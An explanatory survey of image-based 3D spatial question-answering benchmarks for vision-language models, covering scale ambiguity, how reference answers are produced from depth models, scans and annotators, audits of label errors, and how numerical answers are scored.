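# Image-based 3D spatial question answering benchmarks for vision-language models, and what they show about metric reasoning

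## What a spatial question asks, and why one photograph does not fix scale

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most VLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots, with a vision component attached. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors, a projection module converts them into the format of the language model's word representations, and the language model processes the image and question together and produces the answer word by word. Some research models also take a depth map, but the standard design takes only pixels and text, with no distance readings or camera settings.

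Visual question answering is the task of answering questions about a picture. Many of these questions are about what the picture contains, such as the colour of a kettle. Spatial question answering covers where things are, which of them is nearer, and how large they are. A benchmark for it is a fixed set of pictures and questions that researchers use to compare models, with reference answers that count as correct.

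### Three kinds of question

A photograph taken from a kitchen doorway shows a cup and a kettle on the counter and a refrigerator against the far wall. A relative-position question asks about a relation in the picture plane, such as left or right, above or below. For example, "Is the cup to the left of the kettle?" is a relative-position question. A depth-order question asks which of two things is nearer to the camera, but not by how much, as in "Which is nearer, the cup or the refrigerator?" A metric question asks for a quantity in real units, such as "How many centimetres tall is the kettle?" or "How many metres separate the cup from the refrigerator?"

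Much of the literature divides spatial questions into two classes. *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) contrasts qualitative questions (left or right, near or far) with quantitative ones. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between relational tasks and tasks whose answers refer to a 3D coordinate frame. Both divisions put "left of" and "nearer than" in the same class, although the two relations need different information. A program that has found a cup and a kettle in an image can tell which is on the left by comparing their horizontal pixel positions, but it can't tell which is nearer from pixel positions alone.

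Even the easy relations depend on wording. "Left" reverses if the question refers to the left of a person facing the camera. "Above" can refer to height in the photograph or height in space, and a cup at the back of the counter appears higher in the photograph than a cup at the front, though both stand on the same surface.

### The pinhole relation

The simplest mathematical description of a camera is the pinhole model, in which light from the scene passes through a single point and falls on an image plane behind it. For a flat object that faces the camera, with real height H and distance Z, similar triangles give its height in the image:

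h = fH / Z

Here f is the focal length, which sets how strongly the lens magnifies. If f is in pixels and H and Z are in metres, h is in pixels. With f = 1,000 pixels, a cup 0.1 m tall at a distance of 1 m spans 1,000 × 0.1 / 1 = 100 pixels, and so does a cup 0.2 m tall at 2 m. The 0.1 m cup at 2 m also spans 100 pixels if the photographer changes to a lens with f = 2,000 pixels. The image gives only h, which is not enough to determine the three unknowns f, H and Z.

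Scale ambiguity means that a small, near scene and a large, far one can produce the same image. It applies to whole scenes as well as to single cups. If every length in the kitchen doubles, including the camera's height above the floor and its distance from each object, every ratio H/Z stays the same. An accurate doll's house, photographed from proportionally close up, has the same geometry on the image plane as the real house.

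Focal length creates a weaker ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues treat zooming in as indistinguishable from an object moving closer, which is true of one flat object but not of a scene with depth. If two 0.1 m cups stand 1 m and 2 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, they span 100 and 50 pixels. If the camera moves back one metre and its focal length doubles, they span 100 and 67. The ratio of their sizes has changed, so a photograph of a scene with depth contains some information about focal length, but that information is hard to use. In *Metric3D*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) judged the accuracy of methods that estimate focal length from one image to be far from satisfactory, and assumed that the focal length was available. Some later depth models do estimate it from the image.

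Doubling every size and distance in the kitchen, including distances from the camera, leaves the photograph unchanged but doubles every answer in metres. Answers about relative position stay the same because nothing moves in the picture. Answers about depth order also stay the same because the nearer object is still nearer, though working out the order requires evidence about depth.

Research on depth estimation has long distinguished relative depth from metric depth. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, define relative depth as depth up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. If a depth map D is valid, so is αD + β for any positive α. Monocular metric depth estimation predicts the distance in metres to every pixel from a single image, so it must also determine α and β. If the shift is known, only the scale is missing, which is one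 number per photograph. *Visual Attention-based Self-supervised Absolute Depth Estimation using Geometric Priors in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes median scaling, the usual way to supply the scale in experiments. This method multiplies the predicted map by the ratio of the true median depth to the predicted one, so it requires the true depths, which are unavailable for an ordinary snapshot.

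### What the picture offers in place of a ruler

People still see depth in photographs, using cues that vision scientists have catalogued. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tests vision models on six of these cues. The last column of the table follows from the pinhole geometry.

| Cue | In the kitchen photograph | What it gives on its own | What would turn it into metres |
|---|---|---|---|
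| Occlusion | The cup hides part of the kettle | The cup is nearer | Nothing; it gives order only |
| Elevation | The foot of the refrigerator is closer to the horizon line than the foot of a chair | Order, and ratios of distance along the floor | The height of the camera |
| Perspective | The edges of the counter converge | The slant and layout of surfaces, and a clue to the focal length | One known length in the room |
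| Texture gradient | Floor tiles look smaller and denser farther away | The slant of the floor, and ratios of distance | The size of a tile |
| Light and shadow | The cup's shadow meets its base | Evidence that the cup rests on the counter | Nothing by itself; it helps to locate contact points |
| Size | Of two identical cups, one covers fewer pixels | The ratio of their distances | The real size of the cup, and the focal length |

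Most of these cues give only order or ratios, and turning them into measurements requires a known length from outside the picture. Defocus blur is an exception because its amount depends on actual distance and the optics of the lens. *DfD-GS* (2026) uses it as a physical cue to metric scale, arguing that even recent depth models infer absolute depth largely from priors learned in training.

Camera height is a useful outside length because it sets the scale for everything that stands on the same level ground. The horizon line crosses each such object at the height of the camera, which *Estimation of the Horizon in Photographed Outdoor Scenes by Human and Machine* calls the horizon-ratio relation. If the camera was 1.5 m above the floor and the horizon crosses the refrigerator three quarters of the way up, the refrigerator is 2 m tall. Indoors the horizon is hidden, but the converging edges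 of the counter and floor show where it lies. Camera height also gives the distance to the point where an object touches the floor, based on that point's angle below the horizon. Engineers of driving systems can use this because they know where the camera is mounted on the car. Photographs from the internet seldom come with the camera height, and measuring the cup also requires the height of the counter it stands on.

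Focal length converts pixels into angles but does not fix scale on its own, since the same lens could photograph the kitchen and its doubled copy. Some spatial questions can be answered without it. Suppose a cup and a kettle stand at the same distance from the camera, and the cup is known to be 0.1 m tall. If the cup spans 100 pixels and the kettle 220, the kettle is 0.22 m tall, because f and Z cancel out of the ratio. But the distance from the camera to the cup is Z = fH/h, which is 1 m if f = 1,000 pixels and 2 m if f = 2,000. A wrong focal length therefore gives wrong distances from the camera but does not affect heights estimated by comparing objects at the same distance.

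Zhang and colleagues showed how much accuracy a model can lose by assuming the focal length of its training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight VLM, to locate objects in 3D in single frames from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans with measured depth, and then tested it on other ScanNet frames that they had resized. Shrinking an image to 0.8 of its size multiplies the focal length in pixels by 0.8, so a model that still assumes the original focal length should place a cup that is 1 m away at 1.25 m. The detection score (F1, which combines missed and false detections) fell from 45.7 to 24.3 on the shrunken images and to 31.6 on images enlarged by 20%, and the errors in predicted position were systematic. They also claim that training on a mixture of cameras confuses such models, but the support for this is weaker. Training on six datasets instead of one cut Qwen's score to 35.4,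 but a second model, VG-LLM, only fell from 46.5 to 46.0.

Adding the camera's settings to the question does not always help. Grange and Glantz (2026) report in *Seeing Is Not Measuring* that doing so lowered a small VLM's distance score on a video benchmark from 0.46 to 0.17, where 1 is perfect.

### Size priors, in people and in models

The usual size of a familiar object is a length from outside the image that is nearly always available. A size prior is knowledge of how large a kind of object usually is, and it can be used without looking at the image. People use such priors. *Size matters* gives the example of a golf ball and a baseball pictured at the same size, where the golf ball looks closer.

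Maltz, Stubbs and colleagues (2021), in *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects*, measured the effect with solid objects. They made both dice and Rubik's cubes in two sizes, 1.6 cm (a normal die) and 5.7 cm (a normal Rubik's cube). They showed these one at a time in a dark tunnel to 32 people, who indicated size and distance with their fingers. A giant die at 91 cm fills almost the same angle at the eye as a normal die at 25 cm. Looking through a pinhole with one eye, people judged the giant die to be 3.6 cm wide and 39 cm away on average. If they had relied only on the usual size of a die, they would have answered 1.6 cm and 25 cm. The correct answers were 5.7 cm and 91 cm. With both eyes open, which adds information about distance, familiar size still affected judged size, but less.

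A picture lacks the depth information that comes from seeing a scene with two eyes. Kim and Harris (2026), in *The influence of eye level and the horizon*, start from the finding that people judge relative distances in a flat picture reliably and absolute distances badly. In their first experiment, 39 participants held a cereal box while looking at a life-sized corridor projected on a wall. They were accurate when they slid a pictured box of a given size to where it belonged in the corridor. When the place was given and they had to set the size, they made the box too large. Prior knowledge of size is also more reliable for some objects than others. According to work by Haber and Levin, reviewed in *Can People Infer Distance in a 2D Scene*, people estimate size and distance better for things that vary little in size, such as bicycles, than for things like house plants.

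A VLM can use a size prior in the same way. Liao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the height of a stack of towels on a kitchen counter. It combined general knowledge that counters are typically about 36 inches high with an estimate from the picture that the stack was about a third as high, and answered 12 inches. Across the benchmark, 83% of the answers that used a reference object in this way were within a factor of two of the true value, compared with 64% of the others. Some of that gap may come from which questions invited a reference object, though it remained after a statistical control for the length being estimated and the source of the images.

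It is legitimate to assume the usual height of a counter when estimating lengths from a photograph. Since h = fH/Z cannot be solved for H from h alone, any answer in metres must rely on another length. The concern is whether a model then uses the image to correct its assumptions. If the photograph shows an oversized kettle, 0.35 m tall, beside an ordinary cup, an answer based on the ratio of their heights will come out near 0.35 m. A model that answers with the usual height of kettles will be wrong about this one, but on ordinary kettles the two methods give the same number.

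*Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the real sizes of several objects in a room and asks for the size or position of another. People scored 76.8 out of 100 on a sample of the questions and GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, scored 37.8, so the models tested made poor use of the references. But giving true lengths does not entirely separate measuring from recalling typical sizes, because a model could still earn marks by ignoring the references and answering with the typical length of a table.

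A model may thus get the kettle's height right by using its ratio to the cup, the height of the camera, or a focal length learned from the training photographs. It may also ignore the picture and give the usual height of kettles. All of these methods earn the same mark on the benchmark, so a high score does not show which one the model used.

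## How the questions and their reference answers are produced

A benchmark scores a model's answer about a measurement, such as the height of a kettle, by comparing it with a stored reference answer. Few benchmark builders can measure the object themselves, because most of them work with photographs that other people took. They get the reference answer from a depth-estimation model, a 3D scan of the room, a 3D box that an annotator drew around the object, or a person's estimate from the picture. Any of these can be wrong, and the benchmark then penalizes models that measure accurately and rewards any model that makes the same mistake.

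### From web photographs to two billion questions

*SpatialVLM* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published by Google DeepMind researchers in January 2024, describes a pipeline of existing vision models that automatically turns ordinary photographs into spatial questions with answers in metres. The researchers suspected that VLMs were poor at spatial questions because the captioned web images they train on contain little spatial information.

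The pipeline first filters out web images that offer little to ask spatial questions about, such as product pictures, screenshots and paintings. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, compares each image with descriptions such as "an iphone photo of an indoor scene" and "a painting", and the pipeline keeps only the images that look like scene photographs. This step removed 93% of the images. Some descriptions mention an iPhone to favour pictures with the field of view that the depth model handles best.

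A region proposal network then draws rectangles around whatever looks like an object, and a segmentation model picks out the object's pixels inside each rectangle. A captioning model called FlexCap describes each object in one to six words. It can produce "cake shaped like a house", while an ordinary object detector would label every cake "cake".

The metres come from ZoeDepth, a monocular metric depth model. An estimate of the camera's field of view supplies the focal length f in pixels. Together they turn each pixel into a point in space. A pixel u columns to the right of the image centre and v rows below it, at depth Z, lies at

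X = uZ / f, Y = vZ / f

This is the pinhole relation solved for real positions. The kettle's points form a rough 3D copy of its visible side. A few stray points, such as those from pixels on the kettle's outline that were given the depth of the wall behind it, would stretch the copy badly, so a clustering step discards points that lie apart from the main group. A box around the remaining points gives the kettle's width and height.

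The points are still in the camera's coordinates, so if the photographer tilted the camera down, "up" in the picture is not "up" in the kitchen. Another segmentation model therefore looks for horizontal surfaces such as floors and table tops, and an algorithm fits the largest plane through their points, which becomes height zero. If the photograph shows too little floor or table, the pipeline skips every question that depends on the vertical, such as how tall or how high something is. If the kitchen counter fills more of the picture than the floor does, the largest plane may be the counter, and the cup's height above the ground would come out as zero instead of 0.9 m. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) objected in *SpatialRGPT* that the method works only where a floor or table is visible. Their own pipeline uses a model that estimates the camera's tilt from the whole image.

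Two objects can have nearly the same caption, which leaves the question ambiguous, so the pipeline uses CLIP to compare captions. If exactly two are alike, it adds a clause about position, such as "to the left". If three or more are alike, it deletes all of them. This step removed 52% of the objects.

Finally, the pipeline inserts two captions into a template such as "How far apart are [A] and [B]?", and a function computes the answer from the point clouds and boxes. Chen and colleagues count 38 question types, although their appendix describes 43. Each type has about 20 phrasings for the question and 10 for the answer. They also round the numbers as people do. For an estimate of 0.86 m, the stored answer is "1 meter" three times out of four, and otherwise something like "3 feet" or "90 cm".

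The result was 2 billion question-answer pairs on 10 million images, or about 200 per image. Half of the pairs are qualitative and half are quantitative. Chen and colleagues used all of them to train a VLM, which they tested on a much smaller set with answers from people.

### One question from photograph to stored answer

Suppose the kitchen photograph has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the cup and the kettle both stand at a depth of 2 m. The cup is 180 pixels left of the image centre and the kettle 180 pixels right of it. By the formula above, each is 180 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.36 m horizontally from the centre, so they are 0.72 m apart.

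If the depth model places everything 20% too far away, at 2.4 m instead of 2 m, the positions become 0.432 m to either side and the computed distance becomes 0.864 m, which is also 20% too large. Every other length computed from this photograph has the same 20% error, but relative position and depth order stay correct, as they did in the doubled kitchen.

The pipeline then rounds the distance, probably storing 0.864 m as "1 meter", which is 39% more than the true 0.72 m. If a benchmark used this as its reference answer and accepted answers within 25% of it, a model that measured the distance perfectly would fail.

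Depth errors are worse when they differ from object to object. If the depth model places the cup correctly but the kettle 20% too far away, the computed distance between them is 0.89 m, and the cup appears 0.4 m nearer although both are at the same depth, so the depth-order answer is also wrong. The error is largest for objects that are close together. If the cup and kettle are actually 0.20 m apart, the same mistake gives a computed distance of 0.46 m, more than double the true one.

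*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) describes a check of 500 samples from STRIDE-QA, a set of driving questions with generated labels. The check found relatively few failures, defined as errors above 8% in distance or direction. In one, the stored distance to a car was 30.76 m when the car was 24.77 m away, an error of 24%.

Chen and colleagues found that SpatialVLM did well on scenes with objects 1 to 10 m from the camera. The depth model, ZoeDepth, is reliable over the same range, so they concluded that its limits had carried over into the VLM. This is plausible, but they measured the errors against human estimates, which may also get worse with distance.

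Using a depth model to produce a test's reference answers is circular, because a VLM trained on the same model's output would earn marks for repeating the depth model's mistakes. *SpaceVista* (2025), which generates questions at scales from millimetres to kilometres, acknowledges that errors can accumulate in such a pipeline, since depth models do not yet perform well at every scale. It uses human annotations for its whole test set and adds a subset with distances measured in the real world.

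### A test set of human estimates

Chen and colleagues found no suitable public test of metric questions, so they made one. For each image, the pipeline proposed a sample question, and an annotator could use it, write a better one or skip the image. The annotator then looked at the photograph and typed an answer in ordinary language. The set has 331 qualitative and 215 quantitative items. For example, the reference answer for the distance between a fence and some giraffes is "about 5 meters." Later in 2024, Cheng and colleagues noted that the set was not publicly available.

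According to the appendix of *SpatialVLM*, the pipeline only suggested questions for this test set, and people supplied the answers. Liao and colleagues later described the test set as generated automatically and then verified by people, and grouped it with benchmarks that depend on metric depth estimation. Their description fits the training data better.

When annotators estimate the reference answers from the photograph, a model's score measures how closely it agrees with them. The annotators face the same scale ambiguity as the model and also rely on typical object sizes. If the picture shows an oversized kettle 35 cm tall, an annotator may well write "25 cm", and a model that correctly works out 35 cm from the picture will be 40% off the reference answer. Annotators also round their estimates. Chen and colleagues observed that people prefer to call 0.8 m "1 meter", and that agreement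 between annotators was not guaranteed.

Several studies suggest how large the human error might be. As the previous section described, people judge relative distances in pictures better than absolute ones, and *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) reports the same contrast. In *SIRI-Bench* (2025), a video benchmark of geometry problems, participants solved just over 30% of problems to within 20% of the correct value, and about 70% to within 60%. That comparison used only seven problems, and errors could build up over the several steps in each, so it is weak evidence about the error in a single distance estimate.

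Noisy reference answers also make a test less sensitive. Chen and colleagues trained models on a robot dataset with nearly exact distances from a depth camera, adding a different amount of random noise to the training answers for each model. They then compared each model's answers with human answers about robot scenes. The share of model answers between half and twice the human answer was 59.0% with no added noise and 61.1% with the most. They suggest that a VLM can learn a general sense of distance from noisy numbers, but they suspect that the human answers were too noisy to show a difference.

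One advantage of human answers is that they do not share ZoeDepth's particular errors, so SpatialVLM, which learned from ZoeDepth's estimates, could not score well just by reproducing those errors. People are also reliable on qualitative questions, such as whether a palm tree is taller than a parked car. On quantitative questions, a loose tolerance can allow for much of the human error, but at a tolerance of 10%, where SpatialVLM scored 8.4%, the annotators' rounding alone could decide whether an answer counts as correct.

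### Boxes, scans and tape measures

Later benchmarks replaced estimates with measurements. Cheng and colleagues built SpatialRGPT-Bench from existing 3D annotations. Liao and colleagues had experts measure each distance for Q-Spatial Bench. *SD-VLM* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduced MSMU-Bench, whose answers come from 3D scans of rooms.

| Test set | Items | Pictures | Source of the reference answer | How the question identifies an object |
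|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLM's test set | 331 qualitative, 215 quantitative | Mostly web photographs | An annotator's estimate from the photograph | A description in words |
| SpatialRGPT-Bench | 657 qualitative, 749 quantitative | Rooms, streets and simulated scenes | Computed from 3D boxes | A marked region of the image |
| Q-Spatial Bench, scanned rooms | 170 quantitative | 99 ScanNet images | An expert marks both end points in the scan | A description in words |
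| Q-Spatial Bench, new photographs | 101 quantitative | iPhone photographs | Measured on site when the picture was taken | A description in words |
| MSMU-Bench | About 1,000 of both kinds | Images from ScanNet and ScanNet++ | Computed from 3D boxes in the scan | A description, written by a VLM where names clash |

Cheng and colleagues took their boxes from Omni3D, which puts the annotations of several datasets into one format. They used two driving datasets (nuScenes and KITTI), two indoor datasets (SUN RGB-D and ARKitScenes) and Hypersim, a dataset of rendered rooms. The questions cover 88 object classes. Because each box has a position and dimensions in metres, the reference answers do not depend on a depth model.

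A box only roughly matches an object's shape, and the benchmark's builder has to decide what "distance" means between two boxes. If two sofas, each 2 m long, stand end to end with a gap of 0.5 m, their centres are 2.5 m apart. Either 0.5 m or 2.5 m is a reasonable answer to "How far apart are the sofas?" The SpatialVLM pipeline has separate question types for the distance between centres and for the gap. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) measures between centres, while *From Indoor to Open World* (2025), a video benchmark, measures between the closest points and specifies this in the question.

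How depth is defined can reverse the answer to a depth-order question. *The Art of Interrogation* defines an object's depth by the nearest corner of its box, to handle objects that extend toward the camera. If a long dining table reaches from 1.5 m to 3.5 m from the camera and a chair from 1.9 m to 2.3 m, the table is nearer when measured by nearest corner, but the chair is nearer when measured by centre. Whether "the chair" is correct therefore depends on a rule that the question may not mention.

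An axis-aligned box can overstate an object's size because its sides stay parallel to the axes of the scene, whichever way the object faces. A table 1.2 m by 0.6 m that is turned by 30 degrees fills an axis-aligned box 1.34 m by 1.12 m, so its recorded width is 12% too large and its recorded depth nearly double. Cheng and colleagues list this as a limitation of the labels their pipeline generates. They also tried boxes turned to match the object's direction, estimated from the point cloud, and compared both kinds with the human-labelled boxes in Omni3D. The turned boxes had a mean squared error in width of 17.09, against 8.27 for the axis-aligned boxes, because one photograph shows only part of an object and the estimated direction is unreliable. SpatialRGPT-Bench avoids this problem to the extent that it relies on the human-labelled boxes.

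Marked regions remove the ambiguity of names, but many VLMs accept references to objects only as text. Cheng and colleagues put the object's class in front of the question for these models, which does not help much if the image shows several cars. Chen, Lou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL write new descriptions of the objects in SpatialRGPT-Bench and used only some of its question types. SpatialRGPT-Bench scores from different papers can therefore be based on different questions.

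Liao and colleagues considered boxes too coarse. For 170 questions, their experts moved through the 3D point cloud of a ScanNet room, marked the two end points of a distance, and described the distance in words. A language model turned each description into a question, which the researchers checked. Because ScanNet was already public and commercial models might have trained on it, the team also took 101 new photographs and physically measured a horizontal distance in each scene. This is the most direct way to get a correct number, but it is slow, which is one reason the set has only 271 items. Each item therefore accounts for 0.37 percentage points of a model's score, so small differences between models mean little.

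Even when a distance is measured carefully, the question can leave unclear which points it was measured between. If an expert measured from the edge of a lamp's base to the edge of a sofa, but the question only mentions "the distance between the lamp and the sofa", a model may reasonably measure from the middle of the lampshade. The difference is small for objects several metres apart, but for two cups on a table, the choice between rims and centres can change the answer by a factor of two.

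The scan-based method can be scaled up, as in MSMU, a training set with 700,000 question-answer pairs from about 2,000 scanned rooms. MSMU-Bench is a held-out part of it. Chen, Lou and colleagues list every object in a scan with the centre and dimensions of its bounding box, then project the objects onto the photographs taken during the scan to find out which are visible. They drop objects that are cut off by the edge of the picture, are partly hidden behind others or cover fewer than 50 pixels. Where several objects in a picture have the same name, Qwen2.5-VL gives them fuller descriptions, such as "the white table". They chose scans because they think labels from depth and calibration models can contain systematic errors. However, their method still relies on a model for the descriptions, and if it calls the wrong table white, the stored size is accurate but belongs to a different object.

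Benchmarks differ in how they treat the hidden parts of objects. *MM-Spatial* (2025) uses the full dimensions of partly visible objects, so the reference answer for a table half hidden by a sofa is the width of the whole table. To answer correctly, a model must infer the hidden part, and knowledge of typical table widths helps. *MM-Spatial* also allows the question "What is the distance to the chair?" only if there is one chair. *MonoSR* (Wang, He et al., 2025) filters its questions in four stages so that each can be answered from a single image, and people then audited the result.

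### What audits found in 2026

The most detailed audits of 2026 examined video benchmarks. They matter for image benchmarks because both draw on the same collections of scanned rooms.

*ReVSI* (2026) re-examines VSI-Bench, a widely used video test with questions about rooms. It found that the annotations left out some objects visible in the video, misnamed others, and gave some doors and windows implausible heights. The heights came from noisy 3D reconstructions, which can have holes or fragments where the scanner saw too little. Floor areas were also unreliable, because an algorithm had drawn each room's outline around the same noisy points. *ReVSI* re-annotated 381 scenes by hand, checked the bounding boxes against the raw video, and extended a box to the object's real dimensions if part of the object was missing from the scan.

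On the new version, proprietary models' scores stayed the same or rose, while open-source models' scores fell by up to 40%. Wrong labels alone cannot explain the change, because the new version also has a different mix of questions and leaves out some that models could answer from typical sizes. For the camera-settings experiment described in the previous section, Grange and Glantz used questions from the new version because its builders had verified that the objects are visible in the frames a model receives. They wanted to avoid a problem that *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) describes, in which a program writes questions from a scan's object list without checking the frames and so asks about objects that no frame shows.

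Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *ReSTI*, traced all 2,064 questions of STI-Bench, another video benchmark, back to the original annotations. They excluded 282 questions for which they could not establish a unique answer. Of the 1,782 they kept, 652 retained their old value, 547 received a corrected one, and 583 received a new value computed under an explicit definition, because the original definition was invalid, unstated or not comparable. In 1,014 questions, the option marked correct disagreed with the benchmark's own detailed answer. Many of these disagreements involved rounding or formats, but 173 were differences between single numbers that rounding could not explain.

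ScanNet stores camera positions in one coordinate system, while the object annotations in STI-Bench used another, rotated and shifted to line up with the walls. A program must undo that alignment before it can express an object's position relative to the camera. The released answers were consistent with a program that had skipped this step. The object centres in those answers lay a median of 2.61 m from the nearest real object, and one white table was 9.15 m from its true position. After the correction, the median difference from the reconstructed positions was 6 mm.

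This mistake rotates and shifts the room without stretching it, so a table's size and its distance from the sofa would stay correct, but its distance from the camera, depth order and direction would be wrong. Single-image benchmarks perform the same conversion if they take boxes from ScanNet and express them from the camera's point of view, as Xi and colleagues do for the 1,340 questions of Metric-Bench. The audit by Sun and colleagues covers only STI-Bench and gives no evidence of the mistake elsewhere, but it would be easy to check for by projecting each converted box back onto the photograph and seeing whether it lands on the object.

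Outdoor 3D boxes in driving datasets can be misplaced because cars move while the laser scanner sweeps across the scene. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports errors of up to 2.5 m, with fast-moving objects worst affected. An error of 2.5 m is 25% of a 10 m distance and 5% of a 50 m distance. The datasets in that study include Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes but not nuScenes or KITTI, which supply the street scenes in SpatialRGPT-Bench.

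Human-written descriptions can also be wrong when the geometry is right. *Think, Act, Build* (2026) describes a manual review of ScanRefer and Nr3D, two sets of descriptions of objects in scanned rooms. The reviewers found misnamed objects, including an exhaust fan labelled as a picture, and descriptions that contradicted the room's layout.

*MindEdit-Bench* (2026) put all 1,172 of its candidate questions, generated from ordinary photographs, through at least two rounds of human review. Depending on the task, only 54.3% to 72.0% passed unchanged. In a task that asks the model to take another viewpoint within a single photograph, reviewers passed 126 of 199 questions directly, kept another 41 and rejected 32 as ambiguous or mislabelled.

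## How numerical answers are scored

A model isn't expected to give the distance from a cup to a refrigerator to the millimetre, so a benchmark's builders decide how close an answer must be to count as correct, or how much credit a near miss gets. These rules differ enough that the same set of answers can score reasonably well under one and very poorly under another.

### The formulas, applied to one answer

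Let d be the model's answer and d* the reference answer, in the same unit. The absolute relative error gives the size of the mistake as a fraction of the reference answer:

e = |d − d*| / d*

The ratio measure gives the factor by which the two numbers differ:

δ = max(d/d*, d*/d)

A perfect answer has e = 0 and δ = 1. Both measures are relative, because a 10 cm error is large for a cup but trivial for a street.

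Most benchmarks use one of these measures to set a tolerance band, the range of answers around the reference answer that count as correct. Chen and colleagues accepted anything from half to twice the reference answer. Liao and colleagues used the same band, written as δ ≤ 2, and a narrower one, δ ≤ 1.25. Cheng and colleagues required e ≤ 0.25. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), a study of 12 open-weight VLMs, uses accuracy within 10% as its main measure.

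Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, the paper that introduced VSI-Bench, objected that a single threshold covers too narrow a range of errors. They proposed mean relative accuracy (MRA):

MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1[e < 1 − θ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An answer's score is therefore the fraction of the ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that it meets.

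Suppose the true distance is 2.0 m and a model answers 2.64 m. Then e = 0.32 and δ = 1.32.

| Rule | Condition | Answers that pass when the truth is 2.0 m | Mark for 2.64 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to twice | δ ≤ 2 | 1.0 to 4.0 m | Correct |
| 66.7% to 150% | δ ≤ 1.5 | 1.33 to 3.0 m | Correct |
| Within 25% | e ≤ 0.25 | 1.5 to 2.5 m | Wrong |
| Ratio of 1.25 | δ ≤ 1.25 | 1.6 to 2.5 m | Wrong |
| Within 10% | e ≤ 0.10 | 1.8 to 2.2 m | Wrong |
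| Absolute relative error | None; lower is better | Not applicable | 0.32 |
| MRA | e < 1 − θ, ten times | Some credit between 1.0 and 3.0 m | 0.4 |

A 25% error tolerance accepts some low answers that a maximum ratio of 1.25 rejects. If the true value is 2 m, an answer of 1.55 m is 22.5% too low, which is within the tolerance, but the ratio of the true value to the answer is 1.29, which is over the limit.

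The MRA formula itself varies between papers. In comparing an answer's relative error with each threshold, *CORA* (2026) uses "less than", as Yang and colleagues do, while *SpatialDuet* (2026) and *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images, use "at most". The difference affects scores because people and models often give round numbers, whose errors often fall exactly on a threshold. If the true value is 2.0 m, an answer of 1.8 m scores 0.8 with "less than" and 0.9 with "at most".

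All the relative measures divide by the true value, so they become unreliable when it is near zero, as with the difference in height between two cups on the same counter. *From Indoor to Open World* sets a small threshold for such cases in its video questions about motion. When the true value is below the threshold, an answer that is also below it gets full marks, and any other answer is scored with the threshold as the divisor instead of the true value.

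### Averages of the error

Absolute relative error has no upper limit, so a few very wrong answers can dominate its average. Cheng and colleagues report it alongside the success rate within 25%, and the two measures can rank models differently. On questions about height, GPT-4V had the highest success rate, 68.4%, but an average error of 1.57 (157%). One version of their own model, SpatialRGPT, succeeded on 61.7% with an average error of 0.41 (41%). GPT-4V's answers outside the 25% band must therefore have been wrong by more than 400% on average. A single unit mistake can raise the average sharply, since reading a height in centimetres as metres gives an error of 9,900%.

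The error also can't exceed 1 when an answer is too low, but it has no upper limit when an answer is too high. A model that answered "0 metres" every time would have an average error of exactly 1, which is lower than GPT-4V's 2.75 on horizontal distances.

With MRA, one absurd answer loses at most the credit for that question. *QuantiPhy* (2025), a benchmark of physical reasoning, uses MRA instead of an average error partly because it tolerates small imperfections in the data. That tolerance is limited, because full credit requires an error under 5%. If an annotator rounds 0.8 m to 1 m, a model that answers 0.8 m has an error of 20% and scores 0.6.

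### How the band shapes the headline

SpatialVLM's score depends heavily on the range of answers counted as correct. Chen and colleagues report in a table that 37.2% of its answers to the 215 quantitative questions (80 answers) fell between half and twice the human answer, but in the text they describe this as "almost half of the questions".

The figure drops to 10.7% (23 questions) when answers must fall between 66.7% and 150% of the correct value, and to 8.4% (18 questions) when they must be within 10% of it. So 57 of the 80 answers that passed the widest band were off by more than a factor of 1.5.

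Only 5 answers fall between 10% off and a factor of 1.5, while 57 fall between factors of 1.5 and 2. If errors became steadily rarer as they grew, the first range would hold more answers than the second. Rounding may explain part of this, because when the annotator and the model both prefer whole numbers, their answers will often either match or differ by a factor of two, as with 1 m and 2 m. The table could also contain a mistake. In either case, accuracy does not fall smoothly from 37.2% to 10.7%, and a reader could not estimate one figure from the other.

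The choice of band also changes how large an improvement looks. Chen and colleagues compared a training run that kept the model's vision encoder fixed with one that let it change. Letting it change raised the share of answers between half and twice the true value from 34.9% to 37.2%, a relative gain of about 7%. It raised the share within 10% of the true value from 5.6% to 8.4%, a relative gain of 50%. They concluded that a fixed encoder loses fine spatial detail, which may be true, but the gain within 10% comes from six more answers.

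### What a constant guess earns

The closer together the true answers to metric questions are, the better a model can score without measuring anything. *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?* (2016) argues that the sizes of objects of one type follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A bell curve for the sizes themselves would allow apples of negative size, and could make an apple a fiftieth of the usual size more likely than one twice the usual size.

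Suppose the true sizes have a median m and a log standard deviation σ, and a program answers m every time. It falls within a factor k of the truth with probability

2Φ(ln k / σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If σ = 0.4, about two thirds of the objects are between 0.67 and 1.49 times the median. If σ = 0.7, two thirds are between half and twice the median. The table gives what the program would earn, with the last three rows worked out in the same way from the error e.

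| Rule | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 92% | 68% |
| Within a factor of 1.25 | 42% | 25% |
| Within 25% | 48% | 28% |
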